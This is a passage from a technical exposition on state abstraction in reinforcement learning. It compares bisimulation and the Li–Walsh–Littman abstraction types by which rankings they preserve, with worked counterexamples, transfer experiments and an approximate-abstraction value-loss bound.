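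Only the reward difference of 0.4 separates the two dock states. If a weak lift did no damage and unloading always gave a reward of 1, they could stay in the same abstract state, because working would take the robot from either one to the shelf with a low battery, and charging would keep it at the dock.

*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, claims that model irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the reverse, and that bisimulation therefore permits coarser merges. Under the definitions above, this is false because the two conditions are identical. The claim would require a weaker definition of bisimulation or a stronger definition of model irrelevance.

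Bisimulation becomes weaker if actions with different names may correspond to each other. Suppose action $a$ gives reward 1 and action $b$ gives reward 0 in one state, and the rewards are swapped in another. The two states are equivalent if we pair $a$ in the first with $b$ in the second. Model-irrelevance separates them, because a cell-constant policy would choose the wrong action in one of them if they shared a cell. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* defines bisimulation by comparing action labels directly, which excludes such pairings.

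Model irrelevance requires merged states to have the same probability of reaching each cell. A stronger condition would require the same probability of reaching each ground state. Suppose that every action in $s_1$ leads to $u_1$ and every action in $s_2$ leads to $u_2$, with no reward. In both $u_1$ and $u_2$, action $a$ gives reward 1, action $b$ gives reward 0, and either one ends the task. Merging $s_1$ with $s_2$ and $u_1$ with $u_2$ gives a bisimulation, but the stronger condition rules out merging $s_1$ with $s_2$ because they lead to different ground states.

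Either change would make the workshop paper's claim true, but the two terms would then be related differently than in Li, Walsh and Littman's classification.

Bisimulation has another characterisation, which helps to explain how the coarser types differ from it. The Bellman update takes an estimate $f(s,a)$ of the action values and replaces it with

$$R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} f(s',a').$$

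*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* proves that a merge is a bisimulation exactly when this update keeps every cell-constant estimate cell-constant. (An estimate is cell-constant if its value for each action is the same throughout each cell.) If states in the same cell have equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each cell, the update gives them equal values from a cell-constant estimate. Conversely, the update turns the estimate that is zero everywhere into $R(s,a)$, so rewards must agree within each cell. It turns the estimate that is 1 in a single cell $c$ and zero elsewhere into $R(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the probability of reaching $c$, so those probabilities must agree too.

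$Q^*$-irrelevance makes a far smaller demand. It concerns a single estimate, $Q^*$, which the update leaves unchanged.

### "Any policy" in the definition of $Q^\pi$-irrelevance

Li, Walsh and Littman's theorem, as Abel restates it, orders the abstractions from finest to coarsest. Every model-irrelevant abstraction is $Q^\pi$-irrelevant, every $Q^\pi$-irrelevant abstraction is $Q^*$-irrelevant, and so on down the table. The first implication fails if we take the definition of $Q^\pi$-irrelevance literally.

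Abel's formula requires equal values under every policy, and Walsh and colleagues likewise describe the type as preserving the value function "for all policies". In the earlier example, states $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to $u_1$ and $u_2$. If a policy chooses $a$ in $u_1$ and $b$ in $u_2$, and $\gamma = 0.5$, then every action has value 0.5 in $s_1$ and value 0 in $s_2$, although the merge is model-irrelevant.

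The step can fail when a policy acts differently in two merged states, but it is valid if $\pi$ ranges only over cell-constant policies. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related result under this restriction. It shows that, for any policy defined over the abstract states, the coarsest bisimulation merges only states that have the same return distribution for each action. It also notes that an abstraction that has to preserve returns under just one policy should be much coarser than a bisimulation.

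From here on, $Q^\pi$-irrelevance refers only to cell-constant policies. This restriction does not affect $Q^*$, because the proof that model-irrelevance preserves the values under a fixed policy also works for optimal values.

### From finest to coarsest

**Model-irrelevance implies $Q^\pi$-irrelevance.** Let $Q_n(s,a)$ be the expected return over the next $n$ steps when the agent takes $a$ first and then follows a cell-constant policy $\pi$. For $n = 0$ it is zero everywhere. Suppose $Q_n$ is cell-constant. Since $\pi$ takes the same action throughout a cell, the $n$-step value of following $\pi$ is a single number $V_n(c)$ in each cell $c$, and

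$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_c \Big[\sum_{s' \in c} T(s,a,s')\Big] V_n(c).$$

Under model-irrelevance, any two states in a cell have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each cell under each action, so if $Q_n$ is constant on each cell, $Q_{n+1}$ is too. Since $Q_n$ converges to $Q^\pi$ as $n$ grows, $Q^\pi$ is also constant on each cell. The same argument, with the best action in place of the policy's action at each step, proves this for $Q^*$.

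**$Q^\pi$-irrelevance implies $Q^*$-irrelevance.** Under the literal definition, we could let $\pi$ be an optimal policy. Under the restricted definition, we have to show that some optimal policy is cell-constant. We start with any cell-constant policy. Its action values are the same throughout each cell, so we can switch to the action with the highest value in each cell and still have a cell-constant policy. In a finite MDP, repeating this step (policy iteration) reaches a cell-constant optimal policy after finitely many rounds. Its action values are $Q^*$, so $Q^*$ is the same throughout each cell.

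**$Q^*$-irrelevance implies $a^*$-irrelevance, which implies $\pi^*$-irrelevance.** If two states have the same optimal value for every action, they also have the same highest value and the same optimal actions. $\pi^*$-irrelevance is $a^*$-irrelevance without the requirement that the highest values be equal.

None of these implications can be reversed. In the examples below, $\gamma = 0.5$ and each abstraction merges only the two states described. Any action in state $z$ gives a reward of 1. In state $u$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ gives 0. Any action in $z$ or $u$ ends the task.

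| First state | Second state | Satisfies | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| any action pays 0.5 and ends the task | any action pays 0 and leads to $z$ | $Q^\pi$: both worth 0.5 under every policy | model: different immediate rewards |
| any action pays 0 and leads to $z$ | any action pays 0 and leads to $u$ | $Q^*$: both worth 0.5 under optimal play | $Q^\pi$: a policy that takes $b$ in $u$ earns 0.5 from the first and 0 from the second |
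| $a$ pays 1, $b$ pays 0, task ends | $a$ pays 1, $b$ pays 0.8, task ends | $a^*$: $a$ is best and worth 1 in both | $Q^*$: $b$ is worth 0 in one and 0.8 in the other |
| $a$ pays 1, $b$ pays 0, task ends | $a$ pays 0.5, $b$ pays 0, task ends | $\pi^*$: $a$ is best in both | $a^*$: the best values are 1 and 0.5 |

In the first row, an immediate reward in one state exactly offsets a later reward in the other. Model-irrelevance requires rewards and transitions to match separately, so it rules out merging the two states even though they have the same value under every policy. The row also shows that literal $Q^\pi$-irrelevance does not imply model-irrelevance, so neither type contains the other under the literal definition.

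Abel's hallway with only one row of squares merged is a less contrived example for the second row of the table. All the squares in the merged row have the same optimal values, so the merge is $Q^*$-irrelevant. But a policy may move the agent towards the exit from some squares of the next row and keep it against a wall in others. Each square in that next row has its own cell, so the policy is cell-constant, yet it gives the squares in the merged row different values.

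The drawback of the finer types is that they merge fewer states. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the 2006 result that bisimulation gives finer partitions than clustering by Q-values, then relaxes the model conditions to seek more compression. It weights differences in rewards and transitions by how often a particular policy visits the states. In its example of an infinite chain, the whole task collapses into one state under a policy that always moves right, but not under one that always moves left. The extra compression therefore depends on the policy, and the resulting abstraction may be unsuitable for a different one.

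### Planning with merged states

According to Li, Walsh and Littman's planning theorem, an optimal policy of the abstract MDP is also optimal in the ground MDP for the first four types of abstraction. For $\pi^*$-irrelevance, that policy may be suboptimal in the ground MDP.

It is enough to prove the positive part for $a^*$-irrelevance, since the three finer types are special cases. Assume that every ground state has positive weight, and let $v(c)$ be the optimal value that all states in cell $c$ share. Suppose we use $v$ as the value of each cell when evaluating an action in the abstract MDP. Because the abstract rewards and transitions are weighted averages, the result is

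$$\bar R(c,a) + \gamma \sum_{c'} \bar T(c,a,c')\, v(c') = \sum_{s \in c} \omega(s)\, Q^*(s,a).$$

No term $Q^*(s,a)$ in the average on the right exceeds $v(c)$, and the shared optimal action makes every term equal to $v(c)$, so the highest average any action attains is $v(c)$. The function $v$ therefore satisfies the equation that defines the optimal values of the abstract MDP, and because that equation has only one solution, $v$ gives those values. An action attains the highest average only if $Q^*(s,a) = v(c)$ at every state in the cell, so the lifted policy takes an optimal action in every ground state.

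The argument requires only that the weights be positive, so a planner can use any positive weights. Under $a^*$-irrelevance, the weights do affect the abstract values of suboptimal actions, because each value is an average over the states in a cell and may not be correct for any one of them. This doesn't change the policy, but it can affect how actions are ranked. Under $Q^*$-irrelevance, the values being averaged are all equal, so the abstract values are exactly $Q^*$.

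The proof fails for $\pi^*$-irrelevance because a cell may not have a single optimal value $v(c)$. Suppose an agent can go left to a prize room for no reward, or right to an empty room for a reward of 0.1. Any action in the prize room gives a reward of 1, any action in the empty room gives 0, and the task then ends. With $\gamma = 0.5$, going left is worth 0.5 and going right is worth 0.1. All actions are optimal in both rooms, so merging the rooms is $\pi^*$-irrelevant.

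If the prize room has weight $\omega$, the merged room is worth $\omega$ in the abstract MDP. Going left is then worth $0.5\omega$ and going right is worth $0.1 + 0.5\omega$, so the planner goes right whatever the weight and loses 0.4. The abstraction preserves the best action that the two rooms share, but it removes the difference in value between them, which was the reason to go to one rather than the other.

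The optimal policy in this example goes left and then takes the same action in either room, so it is cell-constant. The abstraction can therefore represent this policy, but planning with averaged rewards does not find it. This resolves an apparent inconsistency in Abel's account. His summary table gives $\pi^*$-irrelevance a value loss of zero, yet under his version of the planning theorem such abstractions do not always preserve the optimal policy. The table is correct because Abel defines an abstraction's value loss using the best cell-constant policy. Walsh and colleagues state the theorem for the policy that planning in the abstract MDP produces, which can have a positive loss.

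Merging states of unequal value does not always cause an error. In the warehouse, working is best in both dock states, although one has value 1.143 and the other 0.743. If we merge only these two, with equal weights, and leave the shelf states separate, the merged dock has value 0.914 and planning still finds the optimal policy. The robot never has to choose between going to one dock state or the other, so giving them a single value does not change the policy here. But $\pi^*$-irrelevance does not guarantee that planning with merged states will find the optimal policy.

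### Learning with merged states

A learner often has no model to plan with and must estimate action values from experience. Q-learning is a standard way to do this. Walsh and colleagues consider a version that stores one estimate for each cell and action. After taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receiving reward $r_t$ and arriving in $s_{t+1}$, it moves the estimate $Q(\phi(s_t), a_t)$ part of the way towards the target

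$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s_{t+1}), a').$$

The results are close to those for planning, except that they concern the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each cell.

| Type | Do the estimates converge? | Is the greedy policy optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, $Q^\pi$ and $Q^*$ | yes | yes |
| $a^*$ | not necessarily, but yes if the policy that gathers the experience is fixed | yes |
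| $\pi^*$ | they can converge to misleading values | not always |

For the first three types, the optimal action values are the same throughout each cell. Once the estimates equal these values, the average target equals the current estimate in every ground state of the cell, so changes in how often the learner visits each ground state do not disturb the estimates.

Under $a^*$-irrelevance, changes in the learner's behaviour can affect its estimates. In the pair of states where $a$ yields a reward of 1 in both, while $b$ yields 0 in one and 0.8 in the other, the estimate for $b$ depends on the mixture of states in which the learner has recently tried it. If the learner keeps changing its behaviour, the mixture may keep shifting and the estimate may keep moving between 0 and 0.8. If the behaviour policy is fixed, both the mixture and the estimate settle. The estimate for $b$ stays below the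 estimate for $a$ in either case, so the greedy policy is right even if the estimate for $b$ never settles.

The two rooms show how learning fails under $\pi^*$-irrelevance. If a share $p$ of the learner's visits to the two rooms are to the prize room, the estimate for the merged room tends to $p$. Going left then has an estimated value of $0.5p$ and going right $0.1 + 0.5p$, so the learner comes to prefer the empty room. More experience does not correct the mistake, because going right keeps its advantage of 0.1 even as the learner visits the prize room less often and $p$ falls.

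Walsh and colleagues add that policy search may still work with this abstraction. Policy search compares whole policies by the returns they earn and does not need a value for each cell. In the example, it would find a return of 0.5 for going left and 0.1 for going right. The failure thus comes from combining $\pi^*$-irrelevance with a method that assigns values to cells.

### How much each type compresses

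Walsh and colleagues use a family of small grid worlds to compare three of the types. Each state has four features: the agent's coordinates X and Y, a Color and a Counter. Color and Counter each take $d$ possible values, and $d$ varies between worlds. Anywhere in the grid, the agent can take the action ColorUp, which raises Color by one and gives a reward of $-\text{Color} - 1$, or CounterUp, which raises Counter by one and gives a reward of $-1$. Both features return to zero after reaching their maximum.

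The purpose of the experiment was transfer, meaning the use of knowledge from solved problems to speed up new ones. The authors' algorithm, GATA, first solves a sample of source problems and applies one type of abstraction to each. It then identifies the features on which the cells depend, keeps every feature that is relevant in at least one source problem, and drops the others from the target problem. It can drop a feature if any two states that differ only in that feature always share a cell. (The paper prints this condition as the test for a relevant feature, which must be a slip, since a feature that meets it is irrelevant.)

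| Abstraction used by GATA | Features kept | Growth in the number of states with $d$ | Does abstract planning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X, Y, Color, Counter | proportional to $d^2$ | yes |
| $Q^*$ | X, Y, Color | proportional to $d$ | yes |
| $a^*$ | X, Y | none | yes |
| $\pi^*$ | X | none | no |

With $d = 10$, each grid position corresponds to 100 ground states. $Q^*$-irrelevance reduces these to 10 abstract states, and $a^*$-irrelevance reduces them to one. $Q^*$-irrelevance keeps Color because the value of ColorUp depends on it, even though the optimal policy never takes ColorUp. $a^*$-irrelevance can drop Color because it allows the value of an inferior action to vary within an abstract state.

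$\pi^*$-irrelevance goes further and drops Y, since X alone determines the best action. But positions with the same X can differ in value, and standard planning on X alone produces a suboptimal policy in the target worlds. Walsh and colleagues measure the benefit of transfer as the expected time to find an optimal policy without transfer, divided by the expected time with it. This ratio is zero under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, because the planner never finds an optimal policy. For the other two types, they say it is at least 1. Of the five types, $a^*$-irrelevance gives the smallest abstract problems for which they can guarantee optimal planning.

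The ratio leaves out the work done on the source problems. GATA must compute optimal values before it can find which states to merge under $Q^*$- or $a^*$-irrelevance, so these abstractions cannot reduce the work of solving the source problems. Walsh and colleagues accept what they call "admittedly daunting discovery times" because the same list of features can then be reused on many target problems. Model-irrelevance avoids computing optimal values when the rewards and transitions are known, but it often merges fewer states. The guarantees for transfer also require many source problems. With only a few, or with an unusual target, GATA may drop a feature that the target's optimal policy depends on.

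## Which rankings each exact abstraction preserves

Li, Walsh and Littman's five types of abstraction come with guarantees about the optimal policy. Whether the rest of the ranking is correct depends on how the merged states are used. Abstract planning ranks cells, actions and cell-constant policies by their values in the abstract MDP. Full-environment optimisation scores a trajectory by the discounted sum of the averaged reward $\hat R$ along it, and scores policies, states and actions using those sums and the true transitions. Under model-irrelevance, both uses give correct rankings. Under the four coarser types, a merge that is harmless in abstract planning can still mislead an optimiser in the full environment.

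### Model-irrelevance

Under model-irrelevance, all states in a cell give the same reward for each action, so $\hat R = R$ for any weights, and the true reward is itself a coarse reward. Each trajectory's score equals its true return, and each policy's score equals its true expected return, even if the policy is randomised or treats merged states differently. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are also exact, so all four rankings have the full order guarantee. The guarantee also covers gambles and restricted sets of options, because the scores equal the true values.

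This argument does not depend on the transition condition. Equal rewards within cells are enough for full-environment optimisation, and the ranking stays correct even if the transitions later change. Equal rewards are also necessary if the outcomes include one-step trajectories. If two states in a cell gave different rewards for the same action, their one-step trajectories would be ranked as tied although one earns more.

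The transition condition matters only when planning is also done in the abstract MDP. Suppose a weak lift did no damage in the warehouse, so unloading always gave a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.5$ as before. Merging by location then satisfies the reward condition but not the transition condition, because a robot with a low battery still stalls at the shelf. Planning with the coarse reward and the true transitions gives the optimal policy. With equal weights, the abstract MDP gives values of 1.2 for Dock and 0.4 for Shelf, and at the shelf it gives 0.4 for working and 0.2 for charging. With a low battery, the true values are $1/7$ for working and $2/7$ for charging, which reverses the order. Under the lifted policy, a robot with a low battery keeps trying to work at the shelf, so it stalls and earns nothing.

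Together, the two conditions make a model-irrelevant abstraction what Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call reward-predictive. This means that the starting cell and a sequence of actions are enough to work out the expected reward at each later step. In their example, a three-by-three grid gives a reward of 1 for entering the right-hand column. Merging each column leaves a corridor of three cells, and the actions right, down, right from the left-hand column earn 0, 0 and 1 in both the grid and the corridor. The value of any cell-constant policy follows from such predictions, so the abstract MDP ranks all these policies correctly. A policy that acts differently in two merged states has no abstract value, and only the coarse reward can rank it.

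### $Q^\pi$-irrelevance

If each cell-constant policy's action values are the same for all states in a cell, the abstract MDP still ranks these policies correctly. The averaging argument behind the planning theorem applies to each of them, as it did to the optimal policy, so their values in the abstract MDP equal their true values. The abstract MDP also preserves $V^*$ and $Q^*$ exactly.

However, a $Q^\pi$-irrelevant abstraction can fail to preserve the ranking of trajectories. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose an agent can go to one of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ or $u$, where its actions make no difference. State $s_1$ gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to $y$, which gives 0. State $s_2$ gives 0 and leads to $z$, which gives 1. State $u$ gives 1 and leads to $y$. The task ends after $y$ or $z$. Merging $s_1$ and $s_2$ is $Q^\pi$-irrelevant because both have value 0.9 under every policy. With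 equal weights, the merged state's reward is 0.45.

| Path | True return | Abstract value of the first state | Score under the averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, then $y$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| $s_2$, then $z$ | $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ | 0.9 | $0.45 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.35$ |
| $u$, then $y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The abstract MDP values the merged cell correctly because its errors cancel. The cell gives a reward of 0.45 immediately and then leads to $z$ with probability ½, which adds $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. In the full environment, the optimiser can guarantee reaching $z$ by choosing $s_2$. It then collects half of $s_1$'s reward and all of $s_2$'s later reward, a total of 1.35, so it prefers $s_2$ to $u$ and loses 0.1 in true value. Any alternative with a true value between 0.9 and 1.35 would also be ranked below $s_2$, so the loss can approach 0.45, half of $s_2$'s true value.

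This result depends on the cell weights. With weight $\omega$ on $s_1$, the path through $s_2$ scores $0.9\omega + 0.9$, which exceeds 1 when $\omega > 1/9$. A reward model trained mostly on $s_2$ would therefore rank $u$ correctly, but $Q^\pi$-irrelevance places no condition on the training data.

No other coarse reward on these cells can reproduce the full order of states either. Any such reward must give $s_1$ and $s_2$ the same immediate score, so their totals are equal only if $y$ and $z$ also have equal scores. But $y$ is worth 0 and $z$ is worth 1, so the full order ranks $z$ above $y$.

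Merged states can have different probability distributions over returns even when the merge leaves every policy's expected return correct. In an example from Lehnert and Littman, one state always leads to a reward of 0.5 at every later step, while another leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 at every later step or to no reward at all. The expected rewards are equal, so the two states tie, but someone who wants to avoid the worst case would prefer the first.

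### $Q^*$-irrelevance

Abstract planning gives $V^*$ and $Q^*$ exactly here, so it orders states and actions correctly and finds an optimal policy. It may misorder suboptimal policies, because states that are equally good under optimal play can differ in how much a later mistake reduces value.

Let $\gamma = 0.5$. Every action in $p$ leads to $p'$ and every action in $q$ leads to $q'$, both with zero reward. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 in both $p'$ and $q'$, while action $b$ gives 0 in $p'$ and 0.8 in $q'$. The task then ends. Every action in $p$ and $q$ has an optimal value of 0.5, so the abstraction that merges only $p$ and $q$ is $Q^*$-irrelevant.

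Under a policy that always chooses $b$, $p$ is worth 0 and $q$ is worth $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. With equal weights, both are worth 0.2 in the abstract MDP. Suppose the agent can choose between going to $q$ and going to a state $w$ that gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the task. Counting from arrival, the policy that goes to $q$ and then takes $b$ is worth 0.4, and the policy that goes to $w$ is worth 0.3. The abstract values are 0.2 and 0.3, which reverses the ranking.

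A planner that always finds the optimum never needs this comparison, but an agent that sometimes errs might. If the agent takes $b$ one time in ten, $p$ is worth $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and $q$ is worth $0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.49$. The agent would therefore do better to go to $q$, even though the two states tie under $V^*$.

Full-environment optimisation has no guarantee here either, since the merge of $s_1$ and $s_2$ is also $Q^*$-irrelevant. Fitting a model to $Q^*$ instead of the reward avoids that problem. Even if the model receives only the cell and the action, it can still output $Q^*$ exactly, and an agent that takes the top-scored action in each state acts optimally. But the outputs already include future rewards, so summing them along a trajectory as if they were rewards would count later rewards more than once.

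### $a^*$-irrelevance

States in a cell now share a best action and its value, so the abstract MDP still ranks states correctly by $V^*$. Its top-ranked action in every state is also optimal in the ground MDP, provided every ground state has positive weight. The order of the remaining actions can change.

Suppose three actions each end the task immediately, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 in one state and 1, 0.2 and 0.8 in another. Merging the states with equal weights gives averages of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which tie the second and third actions. Any other weights put those two actions in the wrong order in one of the states. For example, a weight of ¾ on the first state gives averages of 1, 0.65 and 0.35, which is the wrong order for the second state. If the best action became unavailable there, the planner would choose a reward of 0.2 over one of 0.8. Policies are misranked in the same way, since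 always taking the second action and always taking the third earn exactly these rewards.

### $\pi^*$-irrelevance

$\pi^*$-irrelevance requires only the best action to match, so it can tie states of different value. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, give an extreme case in the same grid with a rewarded right-hand column. They treat moving right as the best action everywhere, so all nine squares can share one cell. Moving right earns the reward only from the three squares of the middle column, so with equal weights the one-cell problem gives a reward of $1/3$ for moving right and 0 for any other action. A planner still chooses to move right, but the nine squares are tied, and a step from the left-hand column to the middle, which earns nothing, scores the same $1/3$ as a step that earns 1.

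Giving merged states the same value can also reverse their ranking against states outside the cell. Suppose we merge two rooms worth 1 and 0, with every action equally good in each, and leave a third room worth 0.7 unmerged. The merged rooms have abstract value $\omega$, the weight on the better one. If $\omega$ is below 0.7, the third room ranks above the room worth 1. If $\omega$ is above 0.7, the room worth 0 ranks above the third. Only $\omega = 0.7$ avoids a reversal, but then all three rooms tie. As in the earlier prize room example, a planner that has to choose between merged rooms can also lose the best action and the best policy.

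Policy search avoids these errors and ranks cell-constant policies correctly, because it compares their returns in the real environment.

### Evaluating a policy fixed in advance

Sometimes the task is only to estimate the return of a given policy from data that another policy produced, for instance before a hospital adopts a new treatment rule. This is off-policy evaluation. Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States*, study it with merged states under two conditions:

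- The policy under evaluation must choose each action with the same probability in every state of a cell.
- Given the current cell and action, earlier cells and actions must carry no further information about the current reward or the next cell. This is the Markov property, applied to cells.

Model-irrelevance guarantees the Markov condition but not the condition on the policy. Hao and colleagues therefore add the policy's action probabilities to the abstract description of each state, which splits any cell where those probabilities differ between states. When two candidate policies are compared, an abstraction suitable for evaluating one may be unsuitable for the other.

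They also define a backward condition that can merge states with different rewards. Two states may share a cell if the policy that gathered the data acts the same way in both, and if the preceding cell and action have the same probabilities given either state. For example, suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent enters a state that pays 1 or one that pays 0, whatever it did before. The agent cannot tell from its history which state it is in, so an averaged reward of 0.5 is right after any history. In the merged warehouse, by contrast, a failed attempt to carry a parcel showed that the battery was low. Merging the two coin states gives the correct expected return for every cell-constant policy, so it preserves the order of those policies, but it loses the order of states because it ties a state worth 1 with a state worth 0.

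One method of estimation, marginalised importance sampling, shows again how much equal rewards achieve by themselves. It multiplies each recorded reward by a ratio $w^\pi(s,a)$, which compares how often the policy under evaluation would take action $a$ in state $s$ with how often the data contain that pair. The policy's expected return is then

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ w^\pi(s,a)\, R \right].$$

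If all states in a cell give the same expected reward for an action, the evaluator can add up their visits and use one ratio for the whole cell without changing the result. Once the ratio is known, the formula doesn't depend on transitions, but estimating the ratio from abstract data does.

Matching the values of a single policy is a much weaker condition than $Q^\pi$-irrelevance. In a counterexample from Lehnert and Littman, two states have equal action values under a policy that picks actions at random, but the optimal action is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. An agent that merges them can evaluate the random policy but can never recover the optimal one. Matching visit frequencies is a much stronger condition. Lehnert and Littman prove that a merge is a bisimulation if the merged states have equal rewards and, under just one cell-constant policy, the same expected discounted number of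 visits to each cell for every first action. These visit counts determine the probabilities of moving to each cell, whereas a value combines them into one number, so different futures can produce the same value.

Hao and colleagues tested policy evaluation on merged states in two Atari games and two control problems, a lunar lander and a pole balanced on a cart. They added 292 irrelevant variables to the first control problem and 296 to the second, so that each state had 300. Over 30 trials, a standard estimator was more accurate on every abstraction they gave it than on the original states. Their own method, which alternates between the forward and backward conditions, had the lowest or second-lowest error in each environment. The experiments measured the accuracy of one policy's estimated return, so the $2\delta$ margin from the earlier lemma still applies when comparing two policies. The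 padded problems also favour abstraction, since most of what it discards is the added noise.

### Using the same cells in a new task

An abstraction built for one problem may also be useful for another. Lehnert and Littman tested this with a combination lock. The lock has three dials with five positions each, from 0 to 4, so it has $5^3 = 125$ states. Each of the three actions turns one dial by one position. In the training lock, the right dial is broken and spins at random after every step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when the left and middle dials both reach 4. Ignoring the right dial reduces the 125 states to 25 without losing information needed to predict rewards.

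The researchers used the training lock to learn an approximately reward-predictive abstraction and to compute a $Q^*$-irrelevant one, which they call value-predictive. They then gave each abstraction, with its cells unchanged, to a Q-learning agent on two new locks. For comparison, they ran Q-learning on the original 125 states and with a hand-coded abstraction that ignored whichever dial was broken. They averaged each result over 20 repeats.

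| | Test Lock 1 | Test Lock 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded combination | left 2, middle 3 | left 2, right 3 |
| Broken dial | right | middle |
| Direction of the left dial | reversed | reversed |
| Reward-predictive cells | almost as fast as the hand-coded cells | worse than no abstraction |
| Value-predictive cells | worse than no abstraction | worse than no abstraction |

The value-predictive cells fail in Test Lock 1 because they group positions that require different actions there. In the training lock, the optimal value depends only on how many turns remain. With the left and middle dials at (2,2), each dial needs two turns to reach 4. At (1,3), the left dial needs three and the middle dial one. Both positions are four turns away, and turning either dial leaves three, so all the action values agree and the positions share a cell. In Test Lock 1, the agent has to reach (2,3). The only optimal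 action is to turn the middle dial from (2,2) and the left dial from (1,3). A cell-constant policy has to act the same way in both positions, so it cannot be optimal, however much the agent learns.

The reward-predictive cells keep these positions apart and merge only states that differ in the right dial. That dial is also irrelevant in Test Lock 1, although the rewarded combination and the left dial's direction have changed. The agent has to learn new rewards, transitions and actions, but it can keep the cells. In Test Lock 2, the right dial is part of the winning combination, so a single cell contains both winning and losing states, and the merge that was exact in training violates the reward condition. An engineer who reuses a coarse reward model's input in a new task faces the same problem. The input may need different cells if the rewards change, but new transitions do no harm as long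 as the rewards still agree within each cell.

A single lock task is limited evidence, since its designers knew which dial would be irrelevant. Lehnert and colleagues ran a broader test using all 21,147 ways to divide nine states into cells. They used three families of tasks: grids with a rewarded column, 100 random problems that shared a hidden three-cell structure, and grids with varying walls and goals. For each family, they scored every abstraction on one randomly chosen task, selected the best 5% by reward prediction and the best 5% by the return of the lifted policy, and tested both groups on the remaining tasks. In every family, the group selected for reward prediction gave higher average returns on the new tasks. The advantage shrank in the walled grids when the researchers allowed only three cells. An agent in those grids needs to know its exact position, which three cells cannot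 represent, whichever criterion is used to select the abstraction.

In another of their experiments, agents faced sequences of 20 tasks built from two hidden abstractions, one used about three times as often as the other. An agent that selected abstractions by reward prediction could reach the optimal reward with two, and it correctly learned how often each occurred. An agent that selected them by return could also reach the optimal reward but needed at least four or five abstractions, and with some settings it stored a new one for almost every task.

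The combination-lock agents had only one source task. GATA, the transfer method of Walsh and colleagues, would have kept the right dial for Test Lock 2 if its source tasks had also included a lock with a broken middle dial.

### The rankings side by side

In the table, "full" means the full order guarantee. "Best only" means every top-scored outcome is truly best, but others may be in the wrong order. "None" means even the best outcome may not be ranked first. The four middle columns use the averaged rewards and values of the abstract MDP, with positive weight on every ground state, and the action column compares actions within one state. The last column covers trajectories, all policies, states and actions when an optimiser uses the averaged reward with the true transitions. Equal rewards within cells are enough for its one positive entry, and the example with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $u$ explains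 the other four.

| Abstraction | Trajectories | Cell-constant policies | States by $V^*$ | Actions by $Q^*$ | All four, in the full environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | full | full | full | full | full |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | none | full | full | full | none |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | none | best only | full | full | none |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | none | best only | full | best only | none |
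| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | none | none | none | none | none |

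## Merging states with similar optimal values

Exact abstractions are of little use when no two states are quite alike. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, Abel and colleagues found that no two states had identical optimal action values, so $Q^*$-irrelevance merged nothing. They therefore let two states share a cell if their optimal action values are merely close:

$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

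The rest of the procedure is ordinary abstract planning, and the value loss of the lifted policy is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for any choice of cell weights. Abel and colleagues credit Hutter with a different proof of the same result.

### The bound in three steps

**Abstract values are close to true values.** Let $\bar Q(c,a)$ be the optimal action values of the abstract MDP, and let $D$ be the largest difference between $Q^*(s,a)$ and $\bar Q(\phi(s),a)$ over all states and actions. Abel and colleagues bound $D$ by following the abstract MDP for a number of steps and then switching to the ground MDP. *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki, 2025) gives a shorter argument, which for a single agent goes as follows.

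Take a state $s$ in cell $c$ and compare both $Q^*(s,a)$ and $\bar Q(c,a)$ with the weighted average of $Q^*(g,a)$ over the states $g$ in the cell. Every term of that average is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*(s,a)$, so the average is too. The average and $\bar Q(c,a)$ use the same rewards and the same transitions. They differ only in the values they assign to the next states, which are off by at most $D$ and arrive one step later, so the difference is at most $\gamma D$. Adding the two gaps gives

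$$D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same limit applies to state values, because changing each of several numbers by at most $D$ changes their maximum by at most $D$.

**Each choice loses little.** Let $a^*$ be the best action in $s$ and $\hat a$ the action that the abstract MDP ranks highest in the cell of $s$. By the $2\delta$ lemma, with $\delta = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$,

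$$Q^*(s,a^*) - Q^*(s,\hat a) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the cost of taking $\hat a$ once and acting optimally ever after.

**The losses add up.** The lifted policy $\pi$ may make such a mistake at every step. Its shortfall in $s$ is the cost of the present choice plus the discounted shortfall in whatever state comes next:

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) = \big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\big[V^*(s') - V^\pi(s')\big].$$

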